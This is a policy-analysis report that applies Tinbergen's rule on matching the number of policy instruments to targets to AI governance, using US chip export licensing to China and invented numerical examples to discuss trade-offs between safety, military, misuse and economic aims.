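# Matching Policy Instruments to AI Risks: The Tinbergen Principle Applied to AI Governance

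## Policy targets, policy instruments and four aims of AI policy

The Tinbergen rule, a result in the theory of economic policy, holds that a government that wants to hit several independent targets exactly generally needs at least as many independent instruments. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen developed it around 1952 with problems such as unemployment and inflation in mind, but it applies to any policymaker with more aims than tools. It is relevant to policy on artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have several aims in this area but have relied heavily on one family of tools, controls on the specialised chips that supply computing power.

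A single export licence shows the difficulty. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether a company may sell a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Some approved buyers were added to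 that list only after BIS had approved their licences, if a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) is right. Approved chips have not necessarily been shipped. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200, the best-known chip in question, had so far been "minimal", as AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

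President Biden's government had restricted these chip sales to China because the Chinese military might use the chips, DW notes. When President Trump reopened them in December 2025, he promised in a post to "protect National Security, create American Jobs, and keep America's lead in AI", as quoted in ARY News's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. The licensing rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires exporters to certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, that the use is non-military and that the buyer will screen remote users. None of the conditions listed in the rule's preamble deals with how a model trained on the chips will behave. Yet safety researchers have hopes for this kind of control too. *Computing Power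 and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes using computing power to enforce prohibitions on reckless AI development as well as malicious use.

BIS has to pick one number of chips to approve, but these aims do not all lead to the same number. Someone who cares only about the military balance would approve few or none, while someone who cares about Nvidia's sales would approve most of the 3.4 million. Someone worried about shortages at American data centres would want to know how many chips the factories can make. The number of chips that go to Tencent hardly matters to someone worried about an unsafe model in a California laboratory.

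### Tinbergen and the rule

Tinbergen (1903–1994) earned his doctorate in physics and mathematics, then moved to economics because he wanted to do something about poverty. In 1936 he published the first applied statistical model of a national economy, which described the Netherlands in 22 equations. Based on this model, he recommended devaluing the guilder to reduce unemployment. He shared the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969. His work relevant to this report began in 1945, when he became the first director of the Central Planning Bureau in The Hague, which forecast the effects of economic policy and advised the Dutch government.

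The bureau faced a depleted capital stock, severe inflationary pressure, low employment and an extreme shortage of foreign exchange, as Cornelisse and van Dijk (2006) recount in *Jan Tinbergen (1903-1994)*. Remedies for one problem could easily worsen another. Public spending to create jobs, for example, tends to raise prices and increase imports, which the country lacked the foreign currency to buy. Tinbergen's 1952 and 1956 books on the theory of policy grew out of this work.

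Tinbergen's central idea was to run an economic model backwards. Economists normally use a model to calculate the employment that a given tax rate would produce. A minister who has already decided on an employment target instead needs to find the tax rate that would achieve it. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, described this as inverting the roles of known and unknown variables. Every target becomes a condition to satisfy, and every instrument a number that the government is free to choose. If there are more conditions than free numbers, then in general no choice satisfies them all.

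Suppose a household wants 21°C in the living room and 17°C in the bedroom, but has one thermostat that sets the same temperature in both rooms. The two temperatures are targets, meaning outcomes a policymaker wants, stated as a value to hit or a limit to respect. The thermostat is an instrument, something the policymaker can set directly, such as a tax, a licence rule or a testing requirement. No setting meets both targets. At 21°C the bedroom is four degrees too warm, and a compromise of 19°C leaves both rooms two degrees off. The thermostat is an overloaded instrument because it is expected to meet several targets that call for different settings.

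A second dial that also warmed both rooms equally would not help. The household needs an independent instrument, one that affects the two rooms in different proportions, such as a valve on the bedroom radiator. If the door is open and some of the bedroom's heat reaches the living room, the household can compensate by adjusting the valve and thermostat together. The rule therefore requires enough instruments with different effects, but each instrument can affect more than one target. Sometimes one instrument is enough for two targets, as when a household wants 19°C everywhere and can use the thermostat alone.

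When Trump announced the H200 sales, Nvidia said that having the Commerce Department vet customers would "strike a thoughtful balance" between economic and national security priorities, according to Fortune (2025). In Tinbergen's terms, this is a compromise between two targets that share one instrument. It may well be the best compromise available, but a government with a second independent instrument might not have to make it.

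Little published work, if any, explicitly applies the Tinbergen rule to AI. The closest work is in policy studies. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) draws on research about how well governments calibrate their instruments to their objectives, and about "policy mixes" in which several instruments work together. That literature shares Tinbergen's concern with matching tools to aims but does not use his argument about how many instruments a given number of targets requires. Applying the rule to AI therefore means reasoning from economic theory and the policy record, without an established body of results on AI. Deciding what the targets are is the first step and the one that needs the most care.

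### Four aims

Safe development is the aim of preventing harm from a model's own behaviour, including loss of human control over it. Failure harms the public in the developer's country and abroad, and many of the victims may never have used the model. Achieving this aim requires developers to change how they train, test and contain their systems, whichever country they work in. Two American state laws of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, target this conduct. They require large developers of frontier models (models among the most capable at the time) to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in its primer *Mapping AI Policy*. Policymakers could use those reports to set a measurable target, such as a limit on the yearly number of incidents in which a model escaped its developer's controls. Incident counts are flawed,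 however, because developers who look less carefully will find fewer incidents. A target of having outside evaluators test every frontier model before deployment is easier to verify, though it measures effort more than safety.

Military advantage concerns the balance of military power between states. If this aim fails, the losers are a country's armed forces and the citizens and allies who rely on them. Washington cannot command a foreign military or its suppliers, so it regulates chip exporters and the companies that rent out computing power. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling defined export controls as a means "to reduce the military strength of another country sufficiently to warrant any costs" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2025), and he counted any loss of military strength at home among those costs. A natural target for this aim is a ratio, such as keeping China's total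 stock of AI computing power below some fraction of America's. The January 2026 rule sets a similar limit, capping shipments of a chip to China at half the volume shipped to US customers.

A country can improve the military ratio by holding its rival back or by moving faster itself. This aim is therefore sharply distinct from safe development. If American laboratories cut their testing to speed up, the ratio improves but the risk from the models' own behaviour increases.

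Misuse, which is sometimes counted as part of safety, is harm that people do deliberately with a model, such as in a cyberattack or in weapons work. The two are separate problems because a model that obeys its user perfectly may pose little safety risk but a serious misuse risk. The victims are whoever the attacker chooses, such as a hospital whose records criminals lock. Policy must first of all change the user's conduct, but since attackers seldom cooperate, governments also look to developers who can refuse requests, cloud companies that can close accounts, and laboratory suppliers that can check orders. One possible target is a maximum success rate for expert testers who try to extract working help with a biological weapon. Another is a limit on the number of serious attacks in which AI gave material assistance, though investigators may struggle to establish what the AI contributed. *Mapping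 AI Policy* notes that the capabilities that help attackers also help defenders find and repair weaknesses, so a rule that blocks a capability for everyone may leave some people less secure.

The policy has more than one economic aim. Trump's announcement mentioned jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and the government was to receive a 25% fee on the sales. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler said the exports would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A later notice on remotely rented chips, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), lists the agency's commitment to worldwide adoption of American technology alongside national security. Failure to meet these aims would hurt workers, shareholders, taxpayers and firms that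 cannot get chips, and the outcome depends on what chipmakers, their customers and investors do. Suitable measures are easy to find, such as American firms' share of world AI chip sales, the waiting time for a US customer's order and the revenue from the fee, but improving one can worsen another. When factories are running at capacity, selling an extra chip to China raises sales and revenue but lengthens the wait for US customers, which is presumably why exporters must certify under the rule that their sales won't do so.

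"AI risk" comprises several targets. Three of the four aims concern dangers, each with its own victims and its own group of people who would need to act differently. Refusing to license chips for a Chinese company doesn't change how an American developer tests its models. Compulsory testing in California doesn't reduce a Chinese army's computing budget, and neither measure stops a criminal from running a model that is already on his own machine. Some targets do overlap. Fewer chips in a hostile state's hands might reduce both its military capability and the resources of hackers it shelters. But one instrument is enough for overlapping targets only if they require the same setting of it, and this has to be shown case by case.

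Other attempts to classify AI policy also list several aims. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores each proposal separately on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust and industrial policy. *Mapping AI Policy* divides the harms into six categories, from disinformation to psychological damage. It also contrasts two laws that the press describes as landmark AI legislation: Colorado's, which targets bias in automated decisions, and California's SB 53, which targets catastrophic risk. The primer concludes that lawmakers will probably need many AI bills rather than one, which is close to what Tinbergen concluded using mathematics. Both lists also include aims outside the four used here, such as fairness and privacy, so governments have more than four aims for AI.

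### Why governments reach for compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Compute controls are rules that restrict, track, allocate or price it. The standard case for governing AI this way comes from Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities. They start from the fact that, among the inputs to AI, a chip is a physical object that only one customer can have, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are information that anyone can copy at almost no cost once it leaks.

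Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a data centre whose heavy power use is hard to hide. It is excludable, because a seller or a government can physically keep chips from a buyer. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and the operations they perform, and can write a number into a law. Its supply is also concentrated. A handful of companies dominate several key steps, including chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a government can reach a whole industry through a few firms. Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties let policymakers see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the resources to do so, and enforce rules.

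All four properties show that a government can set the instrument, measure it and enforce the setting. They don't show whether it moves a given target, or by how much compared with the others, which is what matters for the Tinbergen rule. Convenience may even be part of the problem, because officials will be tempted to reuse a convenient instrument for one purpose after another. CEPA, a Washington think tank, makes a similar complaint about US chip policy, which in its view has never settled whether the goal is to slow China, to compete alongside it or to make America resilient regardless.

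Sastry and colleagues were more cautious about compute controls than some later policy was. They wrote that compute "is not the whole story of AI governance" and that small specialised models, for instance in military use, could pose major risks while using too little compute for such controls to catch. They expected better algorithms and hardware to erode the controls over time, and buyers to smuggle chips, evade the rules or develop their own supply. They also warned of threats to privacy and of concentrated power, and advised governments to keep compute controls for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. They disagreed about which of their dozen illustrative mechanisms, from a chip registry to physical limits on networking, would be desirable at all. The variety of mechanisms matters when counting instruments for Tinbergen's principle. A registry and an export ban are both compute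 policy, but they may count as two independent instruments because they affect different people in different ways.

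## How many instruments a set of targets needs

Economists can use a small system of equations, y = Ax + b, to test whether two tools, such as a chip registry and an export ban, count as two separate instruments. The list y holds the targets, for example a country's military lead and the income of its chip industry. The list x holds the instrument settings that the government chooses, and b holds the values that the targets would take if it set every instrument to zero. A is a table with one row per target and one column per instrument. Each column shows how far each target moves when the government raises that instrument by one unit.

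The numbers in the examples below are invented for illustration. Suppose a government has one instrument, the strictness of chip licensing, so x is a single number. Its military lead over a rival is L = 2x, and its chip industry's income is R = 10 − 2x. The government wants both to equal 8. A lead of 8 requires x = 4, which cuts income to 2. An income of 8 requires x = 1, which leaves a lead of only 2.

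No other setting works either. Each unit of strictness adds two points of lead and takes away two points of income, so L and R always add up to 10, while the targets add up to 16. Tinbergen called this kind of policy inconsistent. If the government had more independent instruments than targets, many combinations of settings would hit the targets, and it would have to specify its goals more precisely to choose among them.

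### Choosing what to miss

The government still has to set x somewhere. The usual method, which Henri Theil developed from Tinbergen's analysis, is to minimise a loss function, a weighted sum of how far the policy misses each target. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, point out that this method gives an answer even when there are too few instruments, a case in which Tinbergen's fixed targets generally have no solution.

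In the licensing example, the loss is w(L − 8)² + (R − 8)², where w is the weight on military lead relative to income. With equal weights (w = 1), this becomes (2x − 8)² + (2 − 2x)², which is smallest at x = 2.5. Lead and income are then both 5, and the government misses each target by 3. If the government gives military lead three times the weight of income, the best setting rises to x = 3.25, and it misses the lead target by 1.5 and the income target by 4.5. The table shows two more weights, again with invented numbers.

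| Weight on military lead (w) | Best strictness (x) | Military lead (target 8) | Industry income (target 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 2.6 |

The two misses add up to 6 in every row, so changing the weight only changes how the total is split between the targets. The weight can also be calculated from the choice of x. An official who sets x at 3.25 and calls it a balance between security and commerce is acting as if military lead had three times the weight of income, even if she has never thought about it in those terms. An overloaded instrument thus hides a choice of weights. The public sees only how strict licensing is, and can argue for years about whether it is too strict without anyone stating how much income a point of military lead is worth. Outsiders can't easily work out the weight in a real case, because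 they would need to know the effects in A, and people who disagree about a licence may disagree about those effects as well as about values.

Central banks have had this argument in public. An inflation-targeting bank sets one interest rate but cares about both inflation and output. Svensson (2003), in *The Inflation Forecast and the Loss Function*, writes its loss in each period as ½[(π − π*)² + λx²], where π is inflation, π* is the inflation target, x is the gap between actual and potential output, and λ is the weight on that gap. He argues that banks should publish λ because leaving it out invites misunderstanding. Laurence Meyer, for example, had separated countries whose central banks put prices first from those whose banks had a dual mandate, and Svensson thought this distinction misread what inflation targeters were doing. The economist Charles Goodhart doubted that a committee could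 agree on a formula. Svensson replied that each member could name a weight and the committee could adopt the median. Officials who license chips could do the same, though they would first have to agree on how to measure military lead, which is much harder than measuring inflation.

Squaring the misses is also a choice. Goodhart preferred to add them up without squaring. Svensson objected that a small improvement would then matter as much when inflation was almost on target as when it was far away. Unsquared misses also cause a problem in the licensing example. With equal weights, they add up to 6 at every setting from x = 1 to x = 4, so none of these settings is better than another, and the slightest extra weight on one target moves x all the way to that target's preferred value. The compromise at 2.5 exists only because squaring makes one large miss worse than two medium ones. That seems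 reasonable for income and military lead, but anyone who disagrees will reach a different licensing policy from the same facts.

Tinbergen came to favour stating the weights first. In his Nobel lecture, published as *The Use of Models* (Tinbergen, 1970), he argued that economists should specify as precisely as possible the social welfare function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are for society, before looking for the best policy. He also proposed that East and West each write down its own function to see whether their ultimate aims were so different.

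### Adding a second instrument

Better weights can't get the government to 8 on both targets, but another instrument might. Suppose the government can also pay a research subsidy s to the chip industry. Each unit of subsidy adds 2 to the industry's income and 0.5 to military lead, because the armed forces get better chips. Now L = 2x + 0.5s and R = 10 − 2x + 2s. Setting both equal to 8 and adding the two equations gives 2.5s = 6, so the government hits both targets exactly with s = 2.4 and x = 3.4.

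Licensing can be stricter here than in either of the compromises at 2.5 and 3.25 because the subsidy makes up the income that the industry loses. Each instrument affects both targets, so the two settings have to be chosen together. Robert Mundell's pairing principle covers the separate question of which agency should watch which target. The subsidy also costs money. If the finance ministry insists on s = 1, it has in effect added a third target, and two instruments are again too few.

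Suppose a second restriction z, such as a limit on renting the same chips remotely to the same buyers, replaces the subsidy. Its effects are almost identical to those of licensing, so L = 2x + 2z and R = 10 − 2x − 1.9z. The government still has two instruments and two targets, and the equations still have a solution, z = 60 and x = −56. No government could enact that solution, because a strictness of −56 would mean pushing chips on foreign buyers on an enormous scale while using the other restriction, at an even more extreme setting, to undo the military effect.

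The solution is so extreme because the two restrictions differ by only 0.1 in their effect on income, and the government has to make up the whole shortfall of 6 from that difference. The solution is also very sensitive to small errors in measuring that effect. If the true effect of z on income is −1.8, the solution is z = 30 and x = −26. If it is −2.1, the solution is z = −60 and x = 64, which reverses the advice about which restriction to tighten. If it is exactly −2, there is no solution. A government that can't set either restriction below zero and weights the targets equally does best at x = 0 and z = 2.6, where it misses them by about 2.8 and 2.9. That is only slightly better than licensing alone, which missed both by 3.

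A simple count of instruments overlooks the rank of A, which is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, any column that can be built by scaling and adding the others. The licensing column is (2, −2) and the subsidy column is (0.5, 2), so the rank is two. Pairing licensing with an exact copy of itself would give a rank of only one. So would pairing it with a restriction whose column is (4, −4), which is twice as strong but trades income for lead at the same rate. A government needs a table of rank n to reach any values it chooses for n targets. Acocella and colleagues accordingly treat having as many instruments as targets as necessary, and as sufficient if the instruments are also linearly independent. The near-copy z shows that even this is a minimum. Its table has rank two but is close to having rank one, and a policymaker also needs settings that a legislature could pass.

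*The role of multi-target policy instruments in agri-environmental policy mixes* (Schader, Lampkin and colleagues, 2014) gives the formal definition of independence and then a looser, more applied one, under which two instruments are independent if officials can adjust one without having to change the other. By this definition, support for organic farming and a ban on pesticides are not independent, because the first entails the second. This is a useful check, but passing it isn't enough, because officials could adjust x and z separately and still gain almost nothing from having both.

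Economists met the same problem with monetary and fiscal policy, the two best-known tools of economic policy. In a 1989 lecture in Tinbergen's honour, published as *On the theory of macroeconomic policy* (Tobin, 1990), James Tobin argued that the two can't together deliver full employment and stable prices. He said that, apart from small and short-lived effects on exchange rates, they are collinear for these targets, meaning that their columns are proportional. Lower interest rates and higher public spending both raise total demand, which brings more jobs but also pushes up prices. A government with too much inflation and too few jobs therefore faces the same trade-off whether it uses one tool or both.

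Tobin added that the mix of monetary and fiscal policy affects how a country divides its output between investment and consumption. Low interest rates with a tight budget favour investment, while high rates with a loose budget favour consumption. The two policies are therefore close to one instrument for the targets of jobs and prices, but two instruments for total demand and investment. Whether instruments are independent depends on which targets the government has in mind. Two chip restrictions might act as one instrument for military lead and industry income, but still differ in their effect on a third aim, such as knowing who is training a large model.

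### When fewer instruments are enough

Suppose the government also cares about hackers whom the rival shelters, and that their capacity is H = 10 − x, with a target of 6. This needs x = 4, the same setting that gives a military lead of 8, so one instrument meets both targets. But if the hackers learn to get by with fewer chips, so that H = 10 − 0.5x, the target of 6 needs x = 8 and the government has to choose between the targets again. Schader and colleagues make the general point that with too few instruments, a solution exists only by accident and can't adjust when conditions outside the government's control change.

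Schader and colleagues were writing about farm policy, where critics had used Tinbergen to argue that payments for organic farming are inefficient because they serve many environmental aims at once. To test this, they built a model with three targets: less fossil energy use, more biodiversity and less nitrogen leaching. Three specialised payments each improve one target by 2 units per hectare and cost 1. A broad payment, which represents organic farming, improves all three targets by 1 unit per hectare and also costs 1. The broad payment is therefore half as effective on any single target as the specialised payment for that target.

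When all three targets are equally far off, the cheapest policy is the broad payment alone. When energy has twice as far to go as the other two, the cheapest policy uses the broad payment until biodiversity and nitrogen reach their targets, then the specialised energy payment for the rest. This costs 75, against 100 for specialised payments alone. With three targets, the broad payment is worth including if it is at least a third as cost-effective on each target as the specialised payment for that target, and with twelve targets the threshold falls to a twelfth. The model leaves out administrative costs, which might favour either the broad payment or the specialised ones.

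Tinbergen's rule therefore allows a tool to serve several aims, provided that the government has enough other tools to correct what it leaves undone. This is a fair defence of broad instruments, but it applies less well to chip licensing than to organic farming. The farm payment moves all three targets in the right direction. Licensing, in the example above, increases the military lead but reduces income, so using more of it never brings the government closer to both targets.

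Many policy targets are limits, which are easier to meet than exact values. Suppose the government asks only for a military lead of at least 5 and an industry income of at least 4. The first condition holds when x is 2.5 or more and the second when x is 3 or less, so one instrument can meet both targets at any setting from 2.5 to 3. Schader and colleagues similarly note that in their model a single broad payment may be the efficient choice if the government doesn't mind overshooting some targets.

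Limits don't remove the conflict, however. Because lead and income add up to 10 in the example, one instrument can satisfy any pair of minimums that adds up to 10 or less. If the income minimum rises from 4 to 5, only x = 2.5 satisfies both minimums. If it rises to 6, no setting does. Limits also move the choice of weights to an earlier stage, since whoever picks the minimums decides how much of each aim the country will give up. The limits are at least visible. The January 2026 licensing rule, for example, openly states its cap on shipments to China.

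Some aims are better treated as limits than given weights. Svensson thinks central banks should treat financial stability as a constraint that they can ignore in normal times and should announce when it starts to affect their decisions. A government could treat a severe AI accident the same way, refusing to accept a higher chance of one in exchange for any gain in chip sales. A weighted sum expresses that refusal badly because it always allows some exchange. But a limit that binds reduces the government's freedom to pursue other aims, just as an exact target does. If a safety limit forced the government in the example to keep x at 4, the government would have no freedom left to protect income.

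A government can also sometimes use one instrument twice, at different dates. Suppose it sets x = 4 this year and 0 next year, the resulting lead of 8 lasts through next year, and industry income falls to 2 and then recovers to 8. The government then meets both targets next year with licensing alone. In control theory, which studies how to steer a system over time, the two years' settings would count as two instruments because they have different effects on next year's targets. However, the government misses its income target by 6 this year, and may have to do so again once the lead fades. This approach is therefore more useful to a policymaker who wants to meet both targets by a certain date than to one who has to meet them every year.

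### The criticism from policy design

Scholars of policy design have attacked the rule more broadly. Del Rio and Howlett (2013), in *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design*, conclude that the rule "has little use in any but the most simple circumstances". They take the rule to mean that one tool per target is best, and object that real policies rarely look like that. They sort policies into eight types by whether they involve several goals, several policy fields and several governments, and the four types they expect to be common all have several goals. They add that many such mixes developed haphazardly as governments added new tools and aims to old ones.

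This seems right as a description of how governments work, and Tinbergen would have agreed with much of it. Del Rio and Howlett quote him as writing that complicated systems of economic policy "will almost invariably be a mixture of instruments". They object to the slogan of one tool for each goal, which the mathematics doesn't require. The count is also informative precisely when a policy has many goals, because tools added haphazardly may well be near-copies of each other, like x and z.

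Del Rio and Howlett's point about interactions is harder to answer. Suppose that two tools each have an effect of 1 when used alone. They call it a strong conflict if the two together achieve less than 1, a weak conflict if they achieve between 1 and 2, full complementarity at exactly 2, and synergy above that. In the linear model, effects add up, so it covers only full complementarity. Licensing and the research subsidy could easily interfere with each other. For example, strict licensing shrinks the market for new chips, which may make subsidised research less productive.

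If the interaction subtracts 0.1 times x times s from military lead in the subsidy example, the old settings of 3.4 and 2.4 give a lead of only about 7.2. The government can still hit both targets, but it needs x of about 3.8 and s of about 2.8. Here the interaction changes the required settings but not the number of instruments. That holds as long as small adjustments to the two tools still affect the targets in different proportions. A strong conflict between the tools could break this condition, and then the second tool would not help. Anyone applying the rule should therefore consider how the tools interact, as del Rio and Howlett recommend, instead of adding up their separate effects.

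Del Rio and Howlett also ask who controls the instruments. In the model, one policymaker sets them all. In the United States, BIS decides on chip licences, Congress would have to fund a research subsidy, and California and New York have written their own rules for frontier developers. If Congress sets the subsidy, s, to zero, BIS must again choose between lead and income, however many instruments the country has. Del Rio and Howlett argue that technical analysis gives way to bargaining as more governments become involved, which is consistent with Tinbergen's equations. For conflicts between goals, though, they suggest making the trade-offs explicit and letting policymakers weight the criteria, an approach very close to Theil's loss function.

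The assumption that I would worry about most, if I were advising a government on chips, is an older one.

The counting rule assumes that the effects in A stay the same when policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas criticized this assumption in 1976, arguing that people anticipate what a government will do and adjust to it. Acocella and colleagues accept that the classical conditions hold only in a system that doesn't react to policy. For example, a rival that expects strict licensing will build its own chip factories. If this halves the effect of licensing on military lead, setting x to 3.4 and s to 2.4 gives a lead of 4.6 instead of the 8 the government expected. The government could still reach both targets by raising x to about 5.7 and s to about 4.7, but the rival might then react again.

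Acocella and colleagues respond by applying Tinbergen's count to each player in a game. Suppose two players want different values for the same target. If only one of them has enough independent instruments to meet all its own targets, the shared target takes the value that player wants, and the other's policy has no effect on it. If both have enough, the game has no equilibrium, because one variable can't take two values at once. Military lead is a target of this kind, since whenever the United States is ahead, China is behind by the same amount. Extra instruments can let the United States meet its own aims without choosing between them, but they can't guarantee it a lead that China is able and willing to close.

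## Which instrument should serve which target

In the example with two instruments, a government hits both its targets by setting the strictness of chip licensing at 3.4 and the research subsidy at 2.4. An official who knew how each tool affects each target and controlled both tools could calculate those settings. Real governments usually split the tools between agencies, each of which watches its own target and adjusts when it misses. *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (Mundell, 1962) showed that such agencies can move steadily away from the settings that would hit both targets, even though each responds sensibly to what it sees. Whether they move away from those settings depends on which agency watches which target.

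### Interest rates and budgets

Robert Mundell, then an economist at the International Monetary Fund, considered a country with a fixed exchange rate and no trade controls. Its government wants full employment without inflation, and it wants the money coming in from abroad to match the money going out. The central bank sets the interest rate and the finance ministry sets the budget surplus. Raising either one reduces spending at home, which lowers imports and improves the balance of payments. If they had no other effects, the two tools would affect both targets in the same proportion and count as one instrument. But a higher interest rate also attracts capital from abroad, so it improves the balance of payments more than a larger budget surplus that cuts spending by the same amount. In Mundell's model, even slightly mobile capital makes the tools independent, except in an unlikely case where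 imports respond strongly to interest rates and capital barely does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising either the interest rate or the budget surplus by one point cuts spending by 1. Each unit of lower spending improves the balance of payments by 0.5, and each point on the interest rate also attracts 0.5 in capital. The country has full employment but a payments deficit of 2. The solution is to raise the interest rate by 4 and cut the budget surplus by 4, which leaves spending unchanged and closes the deficit.

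If the finance ministry is responsible for the balance of payments, it raises the budget surplus by 4. This closes the payments deficit but causes a recession, so the central bank, which is responsible for employment, cuts the interest rate by 4. Spending is now back where it started, but capital has left the country and the payments deficit has grown to 4. After another round it is 8. If the two swap responsibilities, the central bank raises the interest rate by 2 to close the deficit, and the finance ministry cuts the surplus by 2 to restore employment. The deficit is then 1, and it halves again with every round. Mundell notes that the result doesn't depend on the authorities taking turns.

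Mundell's principle of effective market classification is to pair each policy with the objective on which it has the most relative influence. In the example, comparing absolute influence would leave the budget without an objective, because the interest rate affects employment as strongly as the budget does and affects the balance of payments more strongly. The budget should serve employment because its effect there is twice its effect on the balance of payments, while the interest rate affects both equally. Mundell called his principle a "necessary companion" to Tinbergen's, which concerns whether a solution exists and where it lies, but not whether a given set of policy responses will lead there.

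The right pairing of instrument and target can change with circumstances. Boughton (2003) recounts in *On the Origins of the Fleming-Mundell Model* that when Mundell introduced the principle in 1960, he found that the target for monetary policy depended on whether the exchange rate was fixed or floating. A government that copied the pairing from a neighbour with a different exchange-rate system could therefore assign monetary policy to the wrong target.

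### Licences, subsidies and separate mandates

In the chip example, military lead is L = 2x + 0.5s and industry income is R = 10 − 2x + 2s, where x is licensing and s is the subsidy. The target for each is 8. Suppose one agency sets licensing and another sets the subsidy, and they take turns, each adjusting its instrument to hit its own target exactly. The table shows the settings after each round, starting from no subsidy.

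| Round | Licensing serves lead, subsidy serves income | Licensing serves income, subsidy serves lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 4, s = 3 | x = 1, s = 12 |
| 2 | x = 3.25, s = 2.25 | x = 13, s = −36 |
| 3 | x ≈ 3.44, s ≈ 2.44 | x = −35, s = 156 |
| 4 | x ≈ 3.39, s ≈ 2.39 | x = 157, s = −612 |

When licensing serves military lead and the subsidy serves income, the distance from the solution shrinks to a quarter of its previous size in each round, whereas it quadruples if the pairing is reversed. Both rates follow from the instruments' relative effects. A unit of licensing changes military lead as much as it changes income, while a unit of subsidy changes lead only a quarter as much as it changes income. Licensing should therefore serve military lead, even though a unit of it changes income as much as a unit of subsidy does.

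No agency could pay a subsidy of −36. If the subsidy stops at zero instead, the licensing agency goes back to x = 1. Licensing then alternates forever between 1 and 13, and the subsidy between 12 and 0. Both agencies are doing exactly what their mandates require, though an outsider might blame the swings on indecision or politics.

In the chip example, even the wrong pairing converges if each agency closes less than two-thirds of the gap between its current setting and the one it wants. The agencies overshoot in alternating directions, and smaller steps reduce the swings. In Mundell's case, the wrong pairing pushes the interest rate ever lower and the budget surplus ever higher, so smaller steps only slow the divergence.

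The right pairing lets agencies with separate mandates work independently. The licensing agency needs to watch only military lead, and the subsidy agency only industry income. Neither needs to know the other's plans or solve any equations, provided that each can measure its own target and has the power to adjust its own instrument. Even a government that doesn't want to divide responsibility this way can use the targets it is missing to tell which instrument is set wrong, as Mundell pointed out for interest rates and budgets. In the chip example, the subsidy must be too small if lead and income are both too low, and licensing must be too strict if lead is too high and income too low.

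The danger is that a mandate assigns an instrument to the wrong target. If BIS set chip licences mainly to help the American technology industry, which was part of Kessler's case for the reopened exports, and Congress funded research subsidies mainly to keep the military lead, they would produce the pairing in the right-hand column. Nobody has measured the real effects well enough to say that this pairing would diverge. But the example shows why "national security" and "competitiveness" are not interchangeable in an agency's mandate, even if the government as a whole wants both.

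With more than two targets, comparing ratios in pairs may not settle which tool should serve which target. It is enough for convergence if, in suitably chosen units, each target responds more to its own tool than to all the other tools combined. A testing requirement for frontier models might well meet this condition for safe development, since chip licences and research subsidies do little to change how an American developer tests its models. It is harder to be confident that any tool meets it for misuse, which several kinds of tool may affect about equally.

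### When one target needs several tools

So far, we have assumed that the effects of each instrument are known. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, dropped this assumption and found that a policymaker should generally use every available instrument, even with only one target. In Tinbergen's theory, one instrument would be enough.

Suppose a government wants a military lead of 8 and has one tool, whose effect per unit averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1. At a setting of x, the lead averages 2x and has a standard deviation of x. The expected loss is the average squared difference between the actual lead and 8, which equals (2x − 8)² + x². A setting of 4 gives an average lead of 8 but an expected loss of 16. The best setting is 3.2, which has an expected loss of 12.8. The government accepts an average lead of only 6.4 because using the tool more would make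 the result more uncertain.

Suppose a second tool has the same average effect and standard deviation, and the errors in the two effects are uncorrelated. The best policy then sets each tool at about 1.78, giving an average lead of 7.1 and an expected loss of about 7.1. The loss has nearly halved because the two tools are unlikely to fall short at the same time. An investor who splits her money between two risky shares benefits in the same way.

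The gain depends on whether the tools would fail for the same reasons. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the expected loss falls only to about 10.1, and if the errors always move together, it stays at 12.8. A licensing rule and a limit on renting the same chips remotely would both become less effective if developers learned to train good models with less computing power, so their errors are probably correlated. A chip restriction and a programme to improve a country's own military technology seem more likely to fail for different reasons. A government that wants insurance should therefore choose tools that work through different mechanisms.

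Equal shares are right only when the tools are equally uncertain. If the second tool's standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, the best policy would use it only a ninth as much as the first. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, goes further and recommends relying on the least uncertain instrument and turning to others only when that one is fully used. In the chip example, this would be the best policy if one tool's effect were known for certain. Williams also stresses that uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the chip example, a government with only one tool still uses it at 80% of the strength it would choose if it were certain of the effect.

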